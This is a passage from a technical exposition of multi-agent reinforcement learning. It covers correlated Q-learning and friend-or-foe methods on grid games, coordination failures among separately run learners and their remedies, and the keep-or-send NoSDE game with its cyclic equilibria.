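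The foe-Q players did even better, with 120 each. Each went up the side because the side guarantees 100, while the middle risks a collision. Their policy isn't an equilibrium, because either player could take the middle and get 125 instead. They kept to it because foe-Q plans for the worst possible opponent, even when the actual opponent is harmless. A high score in self-play is therefore weak evidence of good learning. The same caution applies to the ordinary Q-learners, who matched or nearly matched some version of CE-Q in every grid game without knowing the other player's rewards.

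### Other grids, with the rewards known

Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, compared equilibrium rules on five grid games of their own design. They computed the values by value iteration with full knowledge of the game, which removes sampling noise. Players earned 100 points for reaching a goal and, in most of the games, lost one point per step. Standing still carried no penalty, and the discount factor was 0.95. A coin flip decided who entered a contested cell. Their own algorithm, FolkEgal, treats the whole game as one round of an endlessly repeated game. It looks for the outcome that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone, and it enforces that outcome by threatening to punish defectors.

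| Grid game | CE value iteration | FolkEgal |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 82.8, 82.8 | 82.8, 82.8 |
| Chicken | 88.3, 43.7 | 83.6, 83.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 46.5, 46.5 | 88.8, 88.8 |
| Compromise | 68.2, 70.1 | 78.7, 78.7 |
| Asymmetric | 32.1, 42.1 | 37.2, 37.2 |

The utilitarian, egalitarian and republican rules gave identical results on all five games. This is odd for the Chicken game, where one player took the middle and received 88.3, while the other was left with a barrier and received 43.7. If the mirror-image equilibrium had also been available in the starting stage game, an egalitarian rule could have mixed the two equally and given both players 66. So the settled stage game cannot have contained both equilibria. Self-confirming values like those in Greenwald and Hall's second grid game would produce this pattern, although Munoz de Cote and Littman don't explain it.

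Their Prisoner's Dilemma grid shows a limitation that no rule for choosing among equilibria can remove. Two players can compete for a nearby goal, each with an even chance of reaching it, or each walk a little further to a goal of its own. Going for the nearby goal is better whatever the other player does, so the stage game at that state has only one equilibrium, and CE value iteration finds it. Cooperation would yield nearly twice the reward, but it requires a threat that depends on earlier rounds, which a policy based only on the current state can't make.

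In the Compromise grid, neither player could reach its goal unless the other stepped aside, and the CE policy was more sophisticated than its designers had foreseen. Player A stepped into player B's goal and waited there, which let B pass but not score. B walked to a corner and stayed until A had returned to its starting cell. Both were then three steps from their goals, and they arrived together. The CE policies were Nash equilibria in all five games, including some that the designers had built to defeat the method. The designers said they were surprised by how robust it was. CE value iteration found the fairest outcome only in the Coordination game.

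### Grid soccer

Greenwald and Hall's fourth test was a zero-sum game with no deterministic equilibrium. It is a smaller version of the soccer game on which Littman tested minimax-Q, played on two rows of four cells with a goal at each end. Each player can move in four directions or stay where it is. The moves take effect in random order. If they would put both players in the same cell, only the first player moves, and the second loses the ball if it has it. The game ends when a player carries the ball into a goal. The player whose goal it is gets 100 and the other gets −100, regardless of who carried the ball in.

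As in Littman's version, an attacker with a defender in its way has to be unpredictable. Greenwald and Hall followed a single Q-value in such a position during training to see whether it settled:

- Ordinary Q-learning did not converge. The Q-value kept swinging by as much as the learning rate allowed, and the swings shrank only because the learning rate did.
- Friend-Q converged to a deterministic policy that makes no sense in a zero-sum game. The attacker was content to give up the ball, because it assumed that the opponent would then score on its behalf.
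- Foe-Q converged to a policy in which both players randomise between sticking and moving south.
- All the CE-Q variants converged to the same values as foe-Q, and to the same kind of randomised play.

CE-Q and foe-Q agree in every two-player zero-sum game. Let v be the highest expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee in a stage game. Whatever mixture of actions player 2 uses overall, some fixed action of player 1 earns at least v against it. In a CE, obeying the referee does at least as well as any fixed action, so player 1 expects at least v. By the same reasoning, player 2 expects at least −v. The two expectations sum to zero, so they are exactly v and −v. Every CE of the stage game therefore has the same value, so the selection rule does not affect the update.

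The players don't need the referee here either. Player 2's overall mixture is an optimal defence because no fixed action of player 1 earns more than v against it, and the same goes for player 1's mixture. Each player can therefore take its own probabilities from the CE and randomise in private without loss. This is why even the libertarian rule was harmless in soccer, though it was disastrous in grid game 3.

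### What the 2005 report proved

The 2003 paper's evidence for convergence came from experiments on four small games. Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005), in a technical report also titled *Correlated Q-Learning*, proved that certain variants of CE-Q converge to stationary CE policies in zero-sum games and in common-interest games, where all players receive the same reward.

In a zero-sum game, if the two players' tables start as exact opposites (all zeros, for example), they stay opposites after every update, because the rewards and the equilibrium values both sum to zero. Every stage game during learning is therefore zero-sum, so CE-Q makes the same updates as minimax-Q, and the contraction argument for minimax-Q applies. In a common-interest game, tables that start identical stay identical. The joint action with the highest entry is a CE, since no player can gain by leaving it, and it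 maximizes the sum, the minimum and the maximum of the players' values. The value rule therefore becomes the ordinary maximum of Q-learning, taken over joint actions.

The theorem therefore gave CE-Q a guarantee only where simpler algorithms had one. Zinkevich and colleagues showed in the same year that, for other games, no selection rule is enough to ensure that the values settle on a stationary equilibrium. Greenwald's slides of July 2005 include an example from the original test bed, grid game 1, where value iteration with the egalitarian rule ends in a cycle of policies. Two years earlier, egalitarian CE-Q had scored a perfect 100 for both players in that game.

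## Why separate learners can choose different equilibria

In Greenwald and Hall's experiments, the agents shared their Q-tables and a central mechanism chose each joint action. Agents that run on different machines or have different owners may have neither shared tables nor a central mechanism. Suppose each agent runs its own copy of CE-Q. It observes everyone's actions and rewards, keeps its own tables, solves its own linear program and plays its part of the solution.

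Separate learners can fail in three ways. Their solvers may return different equilibria. They may agree on an equilibrium but draw different joint actions from it. Each may also update its value estimates for earlier states using the value of an equilibrium that the learners never reach. All three can happen in Battle of the Sexes, where (A, A) gives player 1 a reward of 2 and player 2 a reward of 1, (B, B) gives them rewards of 1 and 2, and both get 0 if their choices differ.

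### Different equilibria

The utilitarian rule leaves all mixtures of (A, A) and (B, B) tied. Many linear-programming solvers use the simplex method, which moves between corners of the set of feasible solutions until it stops at one. Here it stops at (A, A) or (B, B), and which one can depend on the order in which the programmer listed the variables.

Suppose that, with no bug in either program, agent 1's solver returns (A, A) and agent 2's returns (B, B). Agent 1 plays A, agent 2 plays B, and each expects 2, but both get 0. If the solvers' answers are swapped, agent 1 plays B, agent 2 plays A, and each expects 1, but both still get 0.

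Two copies of one program can also choose different equilibria if their Q-tables differ slightly. As with Nash-Q, an error of 0.01 in one entry is enough to make a solver choose (A, A) or (B, B). Such differences arise when the agents start from different tables, use different learning rates, miss an observation or receive rewards with independent noise. The differences may shrink with learning, but any difference, however small, decides a tie.

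The solvers are less likely to choose the same equilibrium when there are more players. If each player's solver independently returns one of two equilibria with equal probability, all of them agree with probability 1/2 for two players and 1/16 for five.

### Different draws from one equilibrium

Now suppose both solvers return the same CE, with probability 1/2 on (A, A) and 1/2 on (B, B). If one coin toss decides for both players, each has an expected payoff of 1.5. If each player tosses its own coin, the four joint actions are equally likely, and each player's expected payoff falls to (2 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75.

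If each player independently chooses its favourite with probability x, each expects 3x(1 − x), which is at most 0.75. No pair of independent strategies gives the players equal payoffs above 0.75, whereas the common coin gives each of them 1.5.

With separate draws, the players are also no longer in equilibrium. If player 2 tosses a coin, player 1 gets 2 × 1/2 = 1 by always playing A, which beats 0.75. By the same reasoning, player 2 should always play B. If both do this, they are back at (A, B) and get nothing.

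How much the players lose by drawing their actions separately depends on the game. In the utilitarian CE of Chicken, each driver leaves with probability 3/4. If the drivers draw separately with those probabilities, they crash 1/16 of the time, and each expects 5.0625 instead of 5.25. Players lose nothing when the equilibrium is deterministic, because there is nothing to draw, or when the game is zero-sum. The loss is severe when many players must match. If ten players each toss a coin between A and B, they all choose the same action with probability 1/512.

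### Values from an equilibrium that nobody plays

The third failure needs an earlier state. Suppose that before Battle of the Sexes each player chooses to stop or to go on. Unless both go on, the game ends and each gets a sure 1. If both go on, they play Battle of the Sexes once. (The sums below leave out discounting, because the game has only two steps.)

Agent 1's solver returns (A, A) in the later state, so its tables give continuing a value of 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Stopping gives each player 1. Player 2 loses nothing by continuing, so continuing is an equilibrium, and the utilitarian rule selects it because the total payoff is 3 rather than 2. Agent 2's solver returns (B, B), so its tables have the values 1 and 2, and it also selects continuing. Both agents continue, and agent 1 plays A while agent 2 plays B. Each gets 0, although each expected 2 and could have had a sure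 1 by stopping.

Experience doesn't correct the error, because the CE-Q update for the earlier state uses the value of the equilibrium the solver returned, not the reward the agents later received. The tables for the later state already correctly list a reward of 0 for (A, B), so repeated failures do little to change the entries, and each agent still values going on to that state at 2. An ordinary Q-learner, which keeps values only for its own actions, would at least learn that A no longer earned a reward. The inflated value also spreads to every state from which the agents can reach this one, shrinking by the discount factor at each step.

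Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, noted that, in general, an unresolved coordination problem makes it hard to determine the value of a situation, and therefore which policy is optimal. He proposed adding the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the game and running value iteration on the combined state.

In the example, suppose the agents' mechanism is to toss separate coins until their choices match, then repeat the matching choice. The extended state records whether they have matched yet. If they haven't, and will play only once, Battle of the Sexes is worth 0.75 to each, so both should stop and take the sure 1. If they will face the same choice a hundred times, they should go on, because they can expect one failed visit before they match and an average of 1.5 each per visit after that.

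### What identical tables and rules can fix

If the agents have identical tables and run the same solver with the same method of breaking ties, they get the same distribution at every state, so they no longer pick different equilibria. They also value the earlier state by the equilibrium that both of them play. For example, if both solvers return (A, A), both agents go on, play A, and receive 2 and 1, the values in their tables.

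Agents that compute the same equilibrium can still draw different joint actions from it, because the solver outputs only probabilities. Two identical programs with separate random-number generators will both compute the half-and-half equilibrium and then draw from it independently. This also makes the values wrong, but by less. Both agents assign the earlier state a value of 1.5, give up the sure payoff of 1, and receive 0.75 on average.

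To keep their tables identical, the agents need the same initial values and learning rates, and each must observe every joint action, every agent's reward and every state. They can explore independently, because the update uses the joint action they actually took.

Under the libertarian rule, learners can choose different equilibria even when their Q-tables are identical, because each player has a different objective. In Chicken, each driver's linear program has a unique solution, the equilibrium that driver likes best, so a shared tie-breaking rule doesn't help. Both drivers go straight and crash, and each gets 0.

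Both agents also record a value of 7 for each player, a total of 14, although the total payoff is 12 in the game's best cell and 10.5 in its best CE. With a discount factor of 0.9, each would turn down a sure 6 in the previous state for a supposed 6.3, and they would then crash. Libertarian CE-Q agents collided in the same way in Greenwald and Hall's third grid game.

### Referees, seeds, conventions and messages

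The most direct remedy is a real referee, like the one Hakami and Dehghan assume in their definition of a stationary CE. The referee makes one draw for all the players from a single policy, so they cannot draw differently or follow different equilibria. This requires a trusted party that is present at every step, sees the state, and has a private channel to each player. The referee must also know the equilibrium, and computing it by CE-Q's method requires every player's Q-table.

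A shared random seed can largely replace a third party in coordinating the agents. Each agent runs the same pseudo-random number generator from the same starting number, so at each step they all get the same u between 0 and 1. In Battle of the Sexes, both play A if u is below 1/2 and B otherwise, and each averages 1.5. The agents send no messages after sharing the seed.

Small differences between the agents' solutions matter less when the agents sample from them using a common random draw u. If one agent's solver puts probability 0.50 on (A, A) and the other's puts 0.52, the agents select different joint actions only when u falls between those numbers, which happens 2% of the time. But a shared seed doesn't help if one solver puts all its probability on (A, A) and the other puts it all on (B, B). The agents must also stay in step, because an agent that falls one draw behind is in effect sampling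 independently again.

The larger drawback of a shared seed is the loss of privacy, because an agent that can compute the whole joint action knows what the others will do. The best CE of Chicken depends on private advice. With a shared seed, each driver would know when both were due to leave, and would prefer to stay and get 7 instead of 6. The seed then works only as a public coin, which limits the drivers' total payoff to 28/3, compared with 10.5 with a referee. The loss of privacy doesn't matter for programs that cannot disobey. V-learning, a decentralised algorithm from 2021, relies on a common random index of this kind.

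A fixed convention also removes the need for randomness. *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (Wang and Sandholm, 2002) describes an early scheme by Boutilier in which the agents break ties by choosing actions in lexicographic order. In Battle of the Sexes, this always selects (A, A), so player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. The agents could even out their payoffs by playing (A, A) on even steps and (B, B) on odd ones, but then the policy depends on time and they need a common clock.

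Wang and Sandholm note that a convention may not be available, either because the designer is unable or unwilling to impose one, or because agents that receive independently noisy payoffs may never see a tie, so a tie-breaking rule would never apply. An objective with a unique solution, such as maximizing the entropy of the CE, avoids ties, but the solution usually randomizes over joint actions, so the agents still need a common random draw.

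Agents that can communicate can agree on an equilibrium before each move. If player 1 announces that it will play A, player 2 does best to play A, and player 1 then has no reason to play anything else. But whoever speaks first gets 2 and the other gets 1, so both will want to speak first. One player could instead toss a coin and report the result, but that player can lie. A fairer method is for both players to send a random bit at the same time, then play A if the bits match and B if they don't. Neither player can bias the result as long as the other's bit is random.

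Agents could also send each other their Q-tables from time to time to keep them identical. With four actions per player, a full set of Q-tables has 32 numbers per state for two players and 5,120 for five.

### Adaptive play

Agents that can't communicate may still learn a convention from their shared history. The obvious method, playing a best response to the other agent's last action, can fail. After (A, B) in Battle of the Sexes, player 1 switches to B and player 2 switches to A. After (B, A) they switch back, so they never coordinate. Greenwald worked out the same cycle for a coordination game in which matching gives a payoff of 5 or 4.

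Peyton Young's adaptive play (1993) breaks the symmetry through random sampling. Each player draws K of the last m plays at random and plays a best response to that sample. The two players may draw different samples, so one can keep its action while the other switches. Young proved that in every weakly acyclic game, adaptive play settles on a strict Nash equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone is worse off. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any joint action, some series of best responses by one player at a time leads to a strict equilibrium. Battle of the Sexes and Chicken are both weakly acyclic.

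But it may settle on a bad equilibrium. Greenwald considered a game in which both players get 5 if they choose D and 4 if they choose Q, while a player who chooses Q against D gets 3 and the other gets 0. Players occasionally made mistakes. The process selected Q, the equilibrium that pays less, for all six combinations of memory and sample size that she listed, with memories of up to four plays. Q is the safer choice because a player should switch from D to Q once it thinks the other will choose Q with probability above 1/3, but should switch back only if it thinks the other will choose D with probability above 2/3. Mistakes therefore move the players from D to Q more easily than from Q to D.

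Wang and Sandholm solved this problem for team games, in which all players have the same expected payoff. Their test case has three players with three actions each. If all choose the same action, each gets 10. If all choose different actions, each gets 5. If exactly two choose the same, each gets −20. When all three differ, any player who changes alone brings the payoff down from 5 to −20, so the players are stuck there, and reaching 10 takes two simultaneous changes. Their algorithm, optimal adaptive learning, has each agent do the following in each state:

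1. Build a virtual game that pays 1 for every joint action whose estimated Q-value is within ε of the best, and 0 for all others.
2. Draw K plays at random from the last m in that state.
3. Check whether the others' actions were the same throughout the sample and fit an optimal joint action, and whether the sample contains an optimal joint action. If so, repeat one's own action from the most recent optimal play.
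4. Otherwise, choose at random among the actions that do best in the virtual game against the sample.
5. Explore now and then, less and less often, while still trying every joint action infinitely often.
6. Update the Q-values and lower ε.

The three players can escape the inferior equilibria in the virtual game. If they choose a, b and c, the virtual payoff is 0, and no single player can change it. The third player may therefore switch from c to b without lowering its payoff. The first player then gains by switching to b as well.

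Step 3 handles cases where optimal joint actions overlap. Suppose two players have three optimal joint actions, (a, a), (a, b) and (b, b), and (b, a) is bad. At (a, b), either player can switch alone without loss. Adaptive play picks at random among equally good actions, so eventually both players switch at once, reaching (b, a). Step 3 prevents this by having them repeat the most recent optimal play.

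The tolerance ε handles noisy estimates. Suppose two joint actions are both worth 10, and an agent estimates them at 10.03 and 9.98. With ε at 0.01, the agent would regard only the first as optimal, and another agent might regard only the second as optimal. With ε at 0.1, every agent with errors of this size would accept both. ε must eventually fall to zero, or the agents would keep accepting slightly worse joint actions, but it must fall more slowly than the errors in the Q-values. Wang and Sandholm proved that, under this condition, the agents reach an optimal Nash equilibrium with probability 1 in any team Markov game. Their algorithm was the first with this guarantee.

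Wang and Sandholm's agents estimate the rewards and transition probabilities and compute Q-values from them. Melo and Ribeiro (2007), in *Rational and Convergent Model-Free Adaptive Learning for Team Markov Games*, replaced this step with ordinary Q-learning over joint actions and called the result coordinated Q-learning. Their theorem requires √(log log N / N) divided by the tolerance ε to tend to zero, where N is the number of visits to the least-visited pair of state and joint action. It also requires n players who sample K plays to remember m ≥ K(n + 2) plays, so three players who sample four plays must remember at least twenty.

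In the three-player game, Melo and Ribeiro's learners coordinated on a payoff of 10 per step within a run of 1,000 steps. When two of the players always played actions a and b, the third learned to get 5 per step, the best it could do. In two small grid worlds, two players each had to reach the corner diagonally opposite their start without colliding, and each move failed with probability 0.1. The players learned to coordinate in both worlds, in a run of 10,000 steps on the two-by-two board and 200,000 steps on the three-by-three board.

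Coordinated Q-learning works because all optimal equilibria of a team game have the same value, so the agents can learn the Q-values by taking the maximum over joint actions before they settle on which optimal joint action to play. Melo and Ribeiro point out that this fails for SARSA, a related algorithm that learns the value of the policy the agents are following. SARSA's estimates become correct only once the agents play well, which in turn requires nearly correct estimates.

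Games with conflicting interests have the same circularity. In Battle of the Sexes, the state is worth 2 to one player and 1 to the other, and which player gets 2 depends on the equilibrium they settle on, so neither can compute the right value until they have settled. Adaptive play could still pick one of the two equilibria in a repeated game with fixed payoffs, but its guarantee does not extend to values that change with the equilibrium chosen.

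Agents must also see one another's actions and try every joint action in every state many times. In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2021), agents observe only the state and their own actions and rewards, and still converge to team-optimal policies. The guarantee again covers only teams and games of common interest.

### Who runs the other agents?

Every remedy so far assumes that the other agents cooperate in it. Shoham and colleagues raised this objection against Nash-Q in 2003. They wrote that when a game has several optimal equilibria, the players need an oracle to coordinate their choices, and if they have one, it is unclear why they should use learning to coordinate at all. Assuming an oracle, they wrote, "merely sweeps the problem under the rug". An equilibrium defines when a learner can stop learning, but not what it should do before then.

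In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) extended the criticism to the field's results in general. Most theorems covered self-play, in which every agent runs the same learning procedure, and they asked whether researchers had a better reason for this than technical convenience. They also asked for a learning rule that does nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents, never gets much less than the payoff it could guarantee against any opponent, and does well in self-play.

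CE-Q does not meet this standard. In Chicken, a utilitarian CE-Q driver whose opponent always stays on course keeps leaving with probability 3/4, as its equilibrium prescribes. It earns 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 on average, although it could guarantee itself 2 by always leaving. In Battle of the Sexes, a CE-Q agent whose solver returns (B, B) gets 0 forever against an opponent that always plays A. The agent's Q-values are already accurate, so the losses do not change them, and it never uses the opponent's past actions to predict what the opponent will do.

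An equilibrium learner can also miss gains that come from teaching. Shoham and colleagues gave this example in 2006:

| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Player 1: Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so the only CE is (Down, Left), with payoffs of 2 and 1. But if player 1 keeps playing Up, an adaptive opponent will learn to answer with Right, and the payoffs will be 3 and 2. CE-Q would never do this, because a CE never recommends a strictly dominated action.

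The objection is much weaker if one designer builds all the agents. Greenwald and Hall's experiments fit this use of CE-Q better than they fit separately built agents that learn to coordinate. Shoham and colleagues accepted the design of cooperating controllers as a coherent goal but saw little role for equilibrium in it. Equilibrium removes the incentive to deviate, which is unnecessary when agents cannot deviate from their programs.

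Equilibrium matters to a designer who supplies the system but doesn't control its users. Drivers can ignore a traffic light, and owners can replace their trading or routing programs. If the installed policy is a CE and the referee keeps giving advice, no single owner gains by changing its own program. In Chicken, a designer who maximised the total payoff would tell both drivers to leave, for 6 each, but either driver could then get 7 by staying. The CE has a lower total, 10.5 instead of 12, but neither driver gains by ignoring its advice if the other follows it.

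That protection applies only to the finished policy. During learning, CE-Q needs every player's rewards, and if players report their own, they can gain by lying. In Battle of the Sexes under the utilitarian rule, player 2 need only report 2.1 instead of 2 for (B, B). The reported total for (B, B) is then 3.1, against 3 for (A, A), so the solver always returns (B, B), player 2's favourite outcome.

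## Games where Q-values cycle or hide the equilibrium, 2005

Correlated Q-learning can fail even when a single program keeps the tables, solves every stage game and draws every joint action. Zinkevich and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a two-player, two-state game. They used value iteration, so neither sampling noise nor disagreement between learners can explain the failure. It happens because the equilibrium step can return very different values for almost identical payoffs, and because in some games the Q-table lacks the information needed to compute the equilibrium policy.

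### A tiny change in payoffs, a large change in value

CE-Q's utilitarian rule can jump in the same way as Nash-Q's solver. Suppose player 2 gets 2 + d instead of 2 for (B, B) in Battle of the Sexes. The rule selects (A, A) if d is negative and (B, B) if d is positive, so player 1's value drops from 2 to 1 as d rises past zero. The highest total payoff barely changes, but the players divide it differently, so the update is not a contraction.

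Zero-sum stage games avoid the problem because they have a unique value. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) gives the lack of such a value as one reason why Shapley's value iteration has no general-sum counterpart. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) points out that equilibria of an identical-interest game can also have different values, and that value iteration may then fail to contract. CE-Q avoids this in common-interest games by always choosing the best joint action.

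A jump does no lasting harm if the payoffs eventually stay on one side of it. If the true value of d is 0.5, small errors in the estimates cannot change the choice. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, proved a result of this kind for Nash-Q in games with a fixed maximum number of steps. Besides the usual conditions on learning rates, they require the selected equilibrium's payoffs to vary continuously at the stage games that learning approaches. The proof works backwards from the last step. Nothing follows that step, so its values settle first, then those of the step before it, and so on.

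A game without a last step has no such starting point. A state's value can depend on itself through other states, and a jump at one state can change the payoffs at another in a way that reverses the original choice.

### The keep-or-send game

Zinkevich and colleagues built such a loop with two states. Only player 1 acts in state 1, and only player 2 acts in state 2. The acting player can keep, which leaves the game in the same state, or send, which moves it to the other. The table lists the rewards, with player 1's first.

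| State | Who chooses | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The discount factor is 3/4, so a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 4. Player 1 does best if the game stays in state 2, and player 2 gets its largest reward when player 1 sends.

Only one player acts at a time in these games, so a referee has nothing to correlate. A correlated equilibrium of the stage game only requires the player whose turn it is to take the action with their own highest Q-value. The selection rules can therefore disagree only when that player's two Q-values are equal.

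The game has four deterministic stationary policies, and under each of them one player gains by changing its action for good:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | Player 1, from 4 to 9 by sending |
| Send | Keep | Player 2, from 4 to about 5.1 by sending |
| Send | Send | Player 1, from 0 to 4 by keeping |
| Keep | Send | Player 2, from 0 to 4 by keeping |

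For example, if both keep, player 1 earns 1 per step in state 1. If it sends instead, it gives up one step's reward and then earns 3 per step in state 2, which is worth 3/4 × 12 = 9. Each switch leads to the policy in the next row, and the last leads back to the first row.

Zinkevich and colleagues called games of this type NoSDE games, pronounced "nasty", for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". They defined them as two-player, turn-taking games with two states, at most two actions in each state, and deterministic transitions. They found it surprising that such games need random play. Players in rock-paper-scissors randomise to hide their choices from an opponent who moves at the same time, but in keep-or-send the players take turns and always know the state.

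### The equilibrium probabilities

Every NoSDE game has exactly one stationary equilibrium, which is both a correlated equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium. In keep-or-send, both players randomise in this equilibrium, so each player's two actions must be worth the same to that player.

Keeping is one of player 1's best actions in state 1, so the state is worth as much to player 1 as keeping forever, which is 4. Sending earns nothing now and leads to state 2, so 3/4 of state 2's value must also be 4. State 2 is therefore worth 16/3 to player 1.

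Player 2 has to send with a probability q that gives player 1 that value, 16/3. Player 1 gets 3 + 3/4 × 16/3 = 7 if player 2 keeps and 3/4 × 4 = 3 if player 2 sends. Then 3q + 7(1 − q) = 16/3, so q = 5/12.

The calculation for player 2 has the same form. Player 2's value is 4 in state 2 and must be 16/3 in state 1. In state 1, player 2 gets 3 + 3/4 × 4 = 6 if player 1 sends and 3/4 × 16/3 = 4 if player 1 keeps. If player 1 sends with probability p, then 6p + 4(1 − p) = 16/3, so p = 2/3.

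The Q-values at this equilibrium are:

| Action | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep in state 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Send in state 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Keep in state 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Send in state 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each chooser's own two entries are equal, as they must be. In an MDP, the agent can break such a tie in any way without changing the state's value. In keep-or-send, how player 2 breaks its tie in state 2 doesn't affect its own value, but it can make player 1's value there anything from 3 to 7. Only one way of breaking the tie gives player 1 the value of 16/3 that keeps it indifferent.

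Under the utilitarian rule, CE-Q's values would leave the equilibrium even if its tables started with exactly these numbers. In state 1, the rule would choose sending, for a total of 10 instead of 8. In state 2, it would choose keeping, for a total of 11 instead of 7. Player 1's value for state 2 would then be 7, and player 2's value for state 1 would be 6, when both should be 16/3. In the next round, sending would be worth 4.5 to player 2 and keeping only 4, so player 2 would send.

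### Many games with the same Q-table

A selection rule could be designed to return 2/3 and 5/12 for this table, but it would still fail in other games. *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) shows this by adding the same amount x to player 1's reward for sending in state 1 and to player 1's reward when player 2 keeps in state 2.

Keeping forever in state 1 is still worth 4 to player 1. Sending is now worth x + 3/4 of state 2's value, and this must equal 4, so state 2 is worth 16/3 − 4x/3. If player 2 keeps, player 1's Q-value is

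3 + x + 3/4 × (16/3 − 4x/3) = 3 + x + 4 − x = 7,

the same as before. Every other entry in both players' tables also stays the same. But player 2 now has to give player 1 a different value in state 2, so 3q + 7(1 − q) = 16/3 − 4x/3, and the solution is q = 5/12 + x/3.

| x | Player 1's value for state 2 | Probability that player 2 sends |
|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 6 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 16/3 | 5/12 |
| 1 | 4 | 3/4 |

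Greenwald and colleagues stated the result for every x between −1 and 7/4, so infinitely many games share the same Q-value table, and no two of them have the same equilibrium. These differences affect the players' best replies. If player 2 sends with probability 3/4 in the original game, instead of the equilibrium probability of 5/12, sending is worth only about 2.8 to player 1. Player 1 should then always keep, and player 2's best reply is also to keep.

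The policy cannot be read from the Q-table because each entry is the sum of an immediate reward and a discounted future value. Raising x increases the immediate reward and lowers the discounted future value by the same amount. If player 1's value V for state 2 is also known, player 2's probability is (7 − V)/4.

Zinkevich and colleagues suggested in a footnote that storing state values alongside the Q-values might avoid the problem, but they knew of no algorithm that derived a policy from both and didn't pursue the idea. The remedy also needs correct state values, and CE-Q computes its state values from whichever equilibrium its selection rule picks. Finding stationary equilibria is PPAD-hard, so a method that found the correct values efficiently in every game would contradict the widely held belief that PPAD-hard problems have no efficient algorithms.

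### Policies that repeat in a cycle

If value iteration starts from zero in the original game, the values never settle but approach a pattern that repeats every five rounds. T rounds of value iteration starting from zero solve the game that ends after T steps, so the policy from the last round is the right one for the first step of play, the policy from the round before is right for the second step, and so on. Playing the five policies in the reverse of the order they were computed gives the following schedule. The two numbers after each action are its value and the value of the alternative.

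| Step | Player 1, if in state 1 | Player 2, if in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep (5.19 against 5.13) | Keep (4.37 against 2.62) |
| 2 | Keep (5.59 against 3.84) | Keep (4.49 against 3.49) |
| 3 | Keep (6.12 against 3.43) | Send (4.66 against 4.53) |
| 4 | Send (6.82 against 5.57) | Send (4.71 against 4.21) |
| 5 | Send (6.10 against 4.89) | Keep (4.28 against 1.96) |

After step 5 the schedule returns to step 1. Neither player can gain by departing from it at any step, so it is an equilibrium, although no single row would be one if repeated forever. Zinkevich and colleagues called this a cyclic equilibrium, a finite list of stationary policies that the players follow in rotation. Each policy is a CE of the stage games whose payoffs are computed assuming that the players follow the next policy on the list at the next step. The referee needs a clock as well as a source of randomness. A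 stationary CE is a cyclic equilibrium of length one.

Cyclic equilibria contain no threats. The schedule above depends only on the state and the time, whereas in tit-for-tat a player's next action depends on what the other did. *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (1997) had earlier presented a three-player game whose only equilibria are cyclic. Finite discounted games always have a stationary equilibrium, so keep-or-send has the randomised solution as well as the cycle.

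Both players earn more under the cycle than under the stationary equilibrium. In the long run, the cycle spends one step in five in state 1 and gives average rewards per step of 1.8 for player 1 and 1.2 for player 2, compared with about 1.21 and 1.13 under the stationary equilibrium. However, the players can now mis-coordinate in a new way, because they must agree on the time. If player 2's clock runs two steps behind player 1's, the game spends four steps in five in state 1 and each player averages only 0.6.

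Extracting a cycle from value iteration takes little extra work:

1. Run value iteration for T rounds and store the state values and the policy of every round.
2. Compare the final state values with those of earlier rounds, and let k be the number of rounds back to the closest match.
3. Return the last k policies in reverse order.

If the matching values differ by at most ε, no player can gain more than εγ/(1 − γᵏ) by deviating from the cycle. With γ = 3/4, k = 5 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is slightly below 0.0001. Because the state values are bounded, some pair of rounds must eventually match to any desired accuracy. Any finite game therefore has an approximate cyclic equilibrium that the procedure can find, but this argument gives no limit on the number of rounds or the length of the cycle. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that in NoSDE games, the procedure with the utilitarian rule finds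 an exact cyclic equilibrium after finitely many rounds, from any starting values.

Cycles can be very long. In a second game from the same group, player A can quit in state A, ending the game with rewards of 1 for A and −2 for B. Player B can quit in state B, ending it with 2 for A and −1 for B. If a player sends instead of quitting, the game moves to the other state with no reward. Player A prefers to wait for B to quit as long as the reward of 2 is worth more than 1 after discounting. Zinkevich and colleagues reported cycles of 4 policies at a discount factor of 2/3, 8 at 0.9 and more than 693,000 at 0.999999. The last figure is close to the number of steps it takes discounting to halve a reward. A policy that long would be hard to store or coordinate on.

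### What the theorems rule out

The main theorem shows that for every NoSDE game, there is another NoSDE game with the same transitions and equilibrium Q-values but a different equilibrium policy and different state values. A procedure that computes a stationary policy from the Q-table alone must therefore fail in at least one of the two games. More data or a better selection rule cannot help, because both games have the same correct Q-table.

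Value iteration with the utilitarian rule doesn't converge to the values of the stationary equilibrium in any NoSDE game, whatever the starting values. In the original keep-or-send game, value iteration starting from zero doesn't converge to the equilibrium values under any selection rule. This theorem doesn't cover friend-or-foe value iteration, whose policies need not be equilibria of the stage games. Friend-or-foe value iteration does converge in keep-or-send, but to bad policies. Friend players both send, and player 1 expects 9 but receives 0. Foe players both keep, and player 1 receives 4 when it could have 9.

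These theorems don't affect CE-Q's guarantees in zero-sum and common-interest games. A stationary equilibrium always exists, so an algorithm can still aim for one if it uses more than Q-values to reach it.

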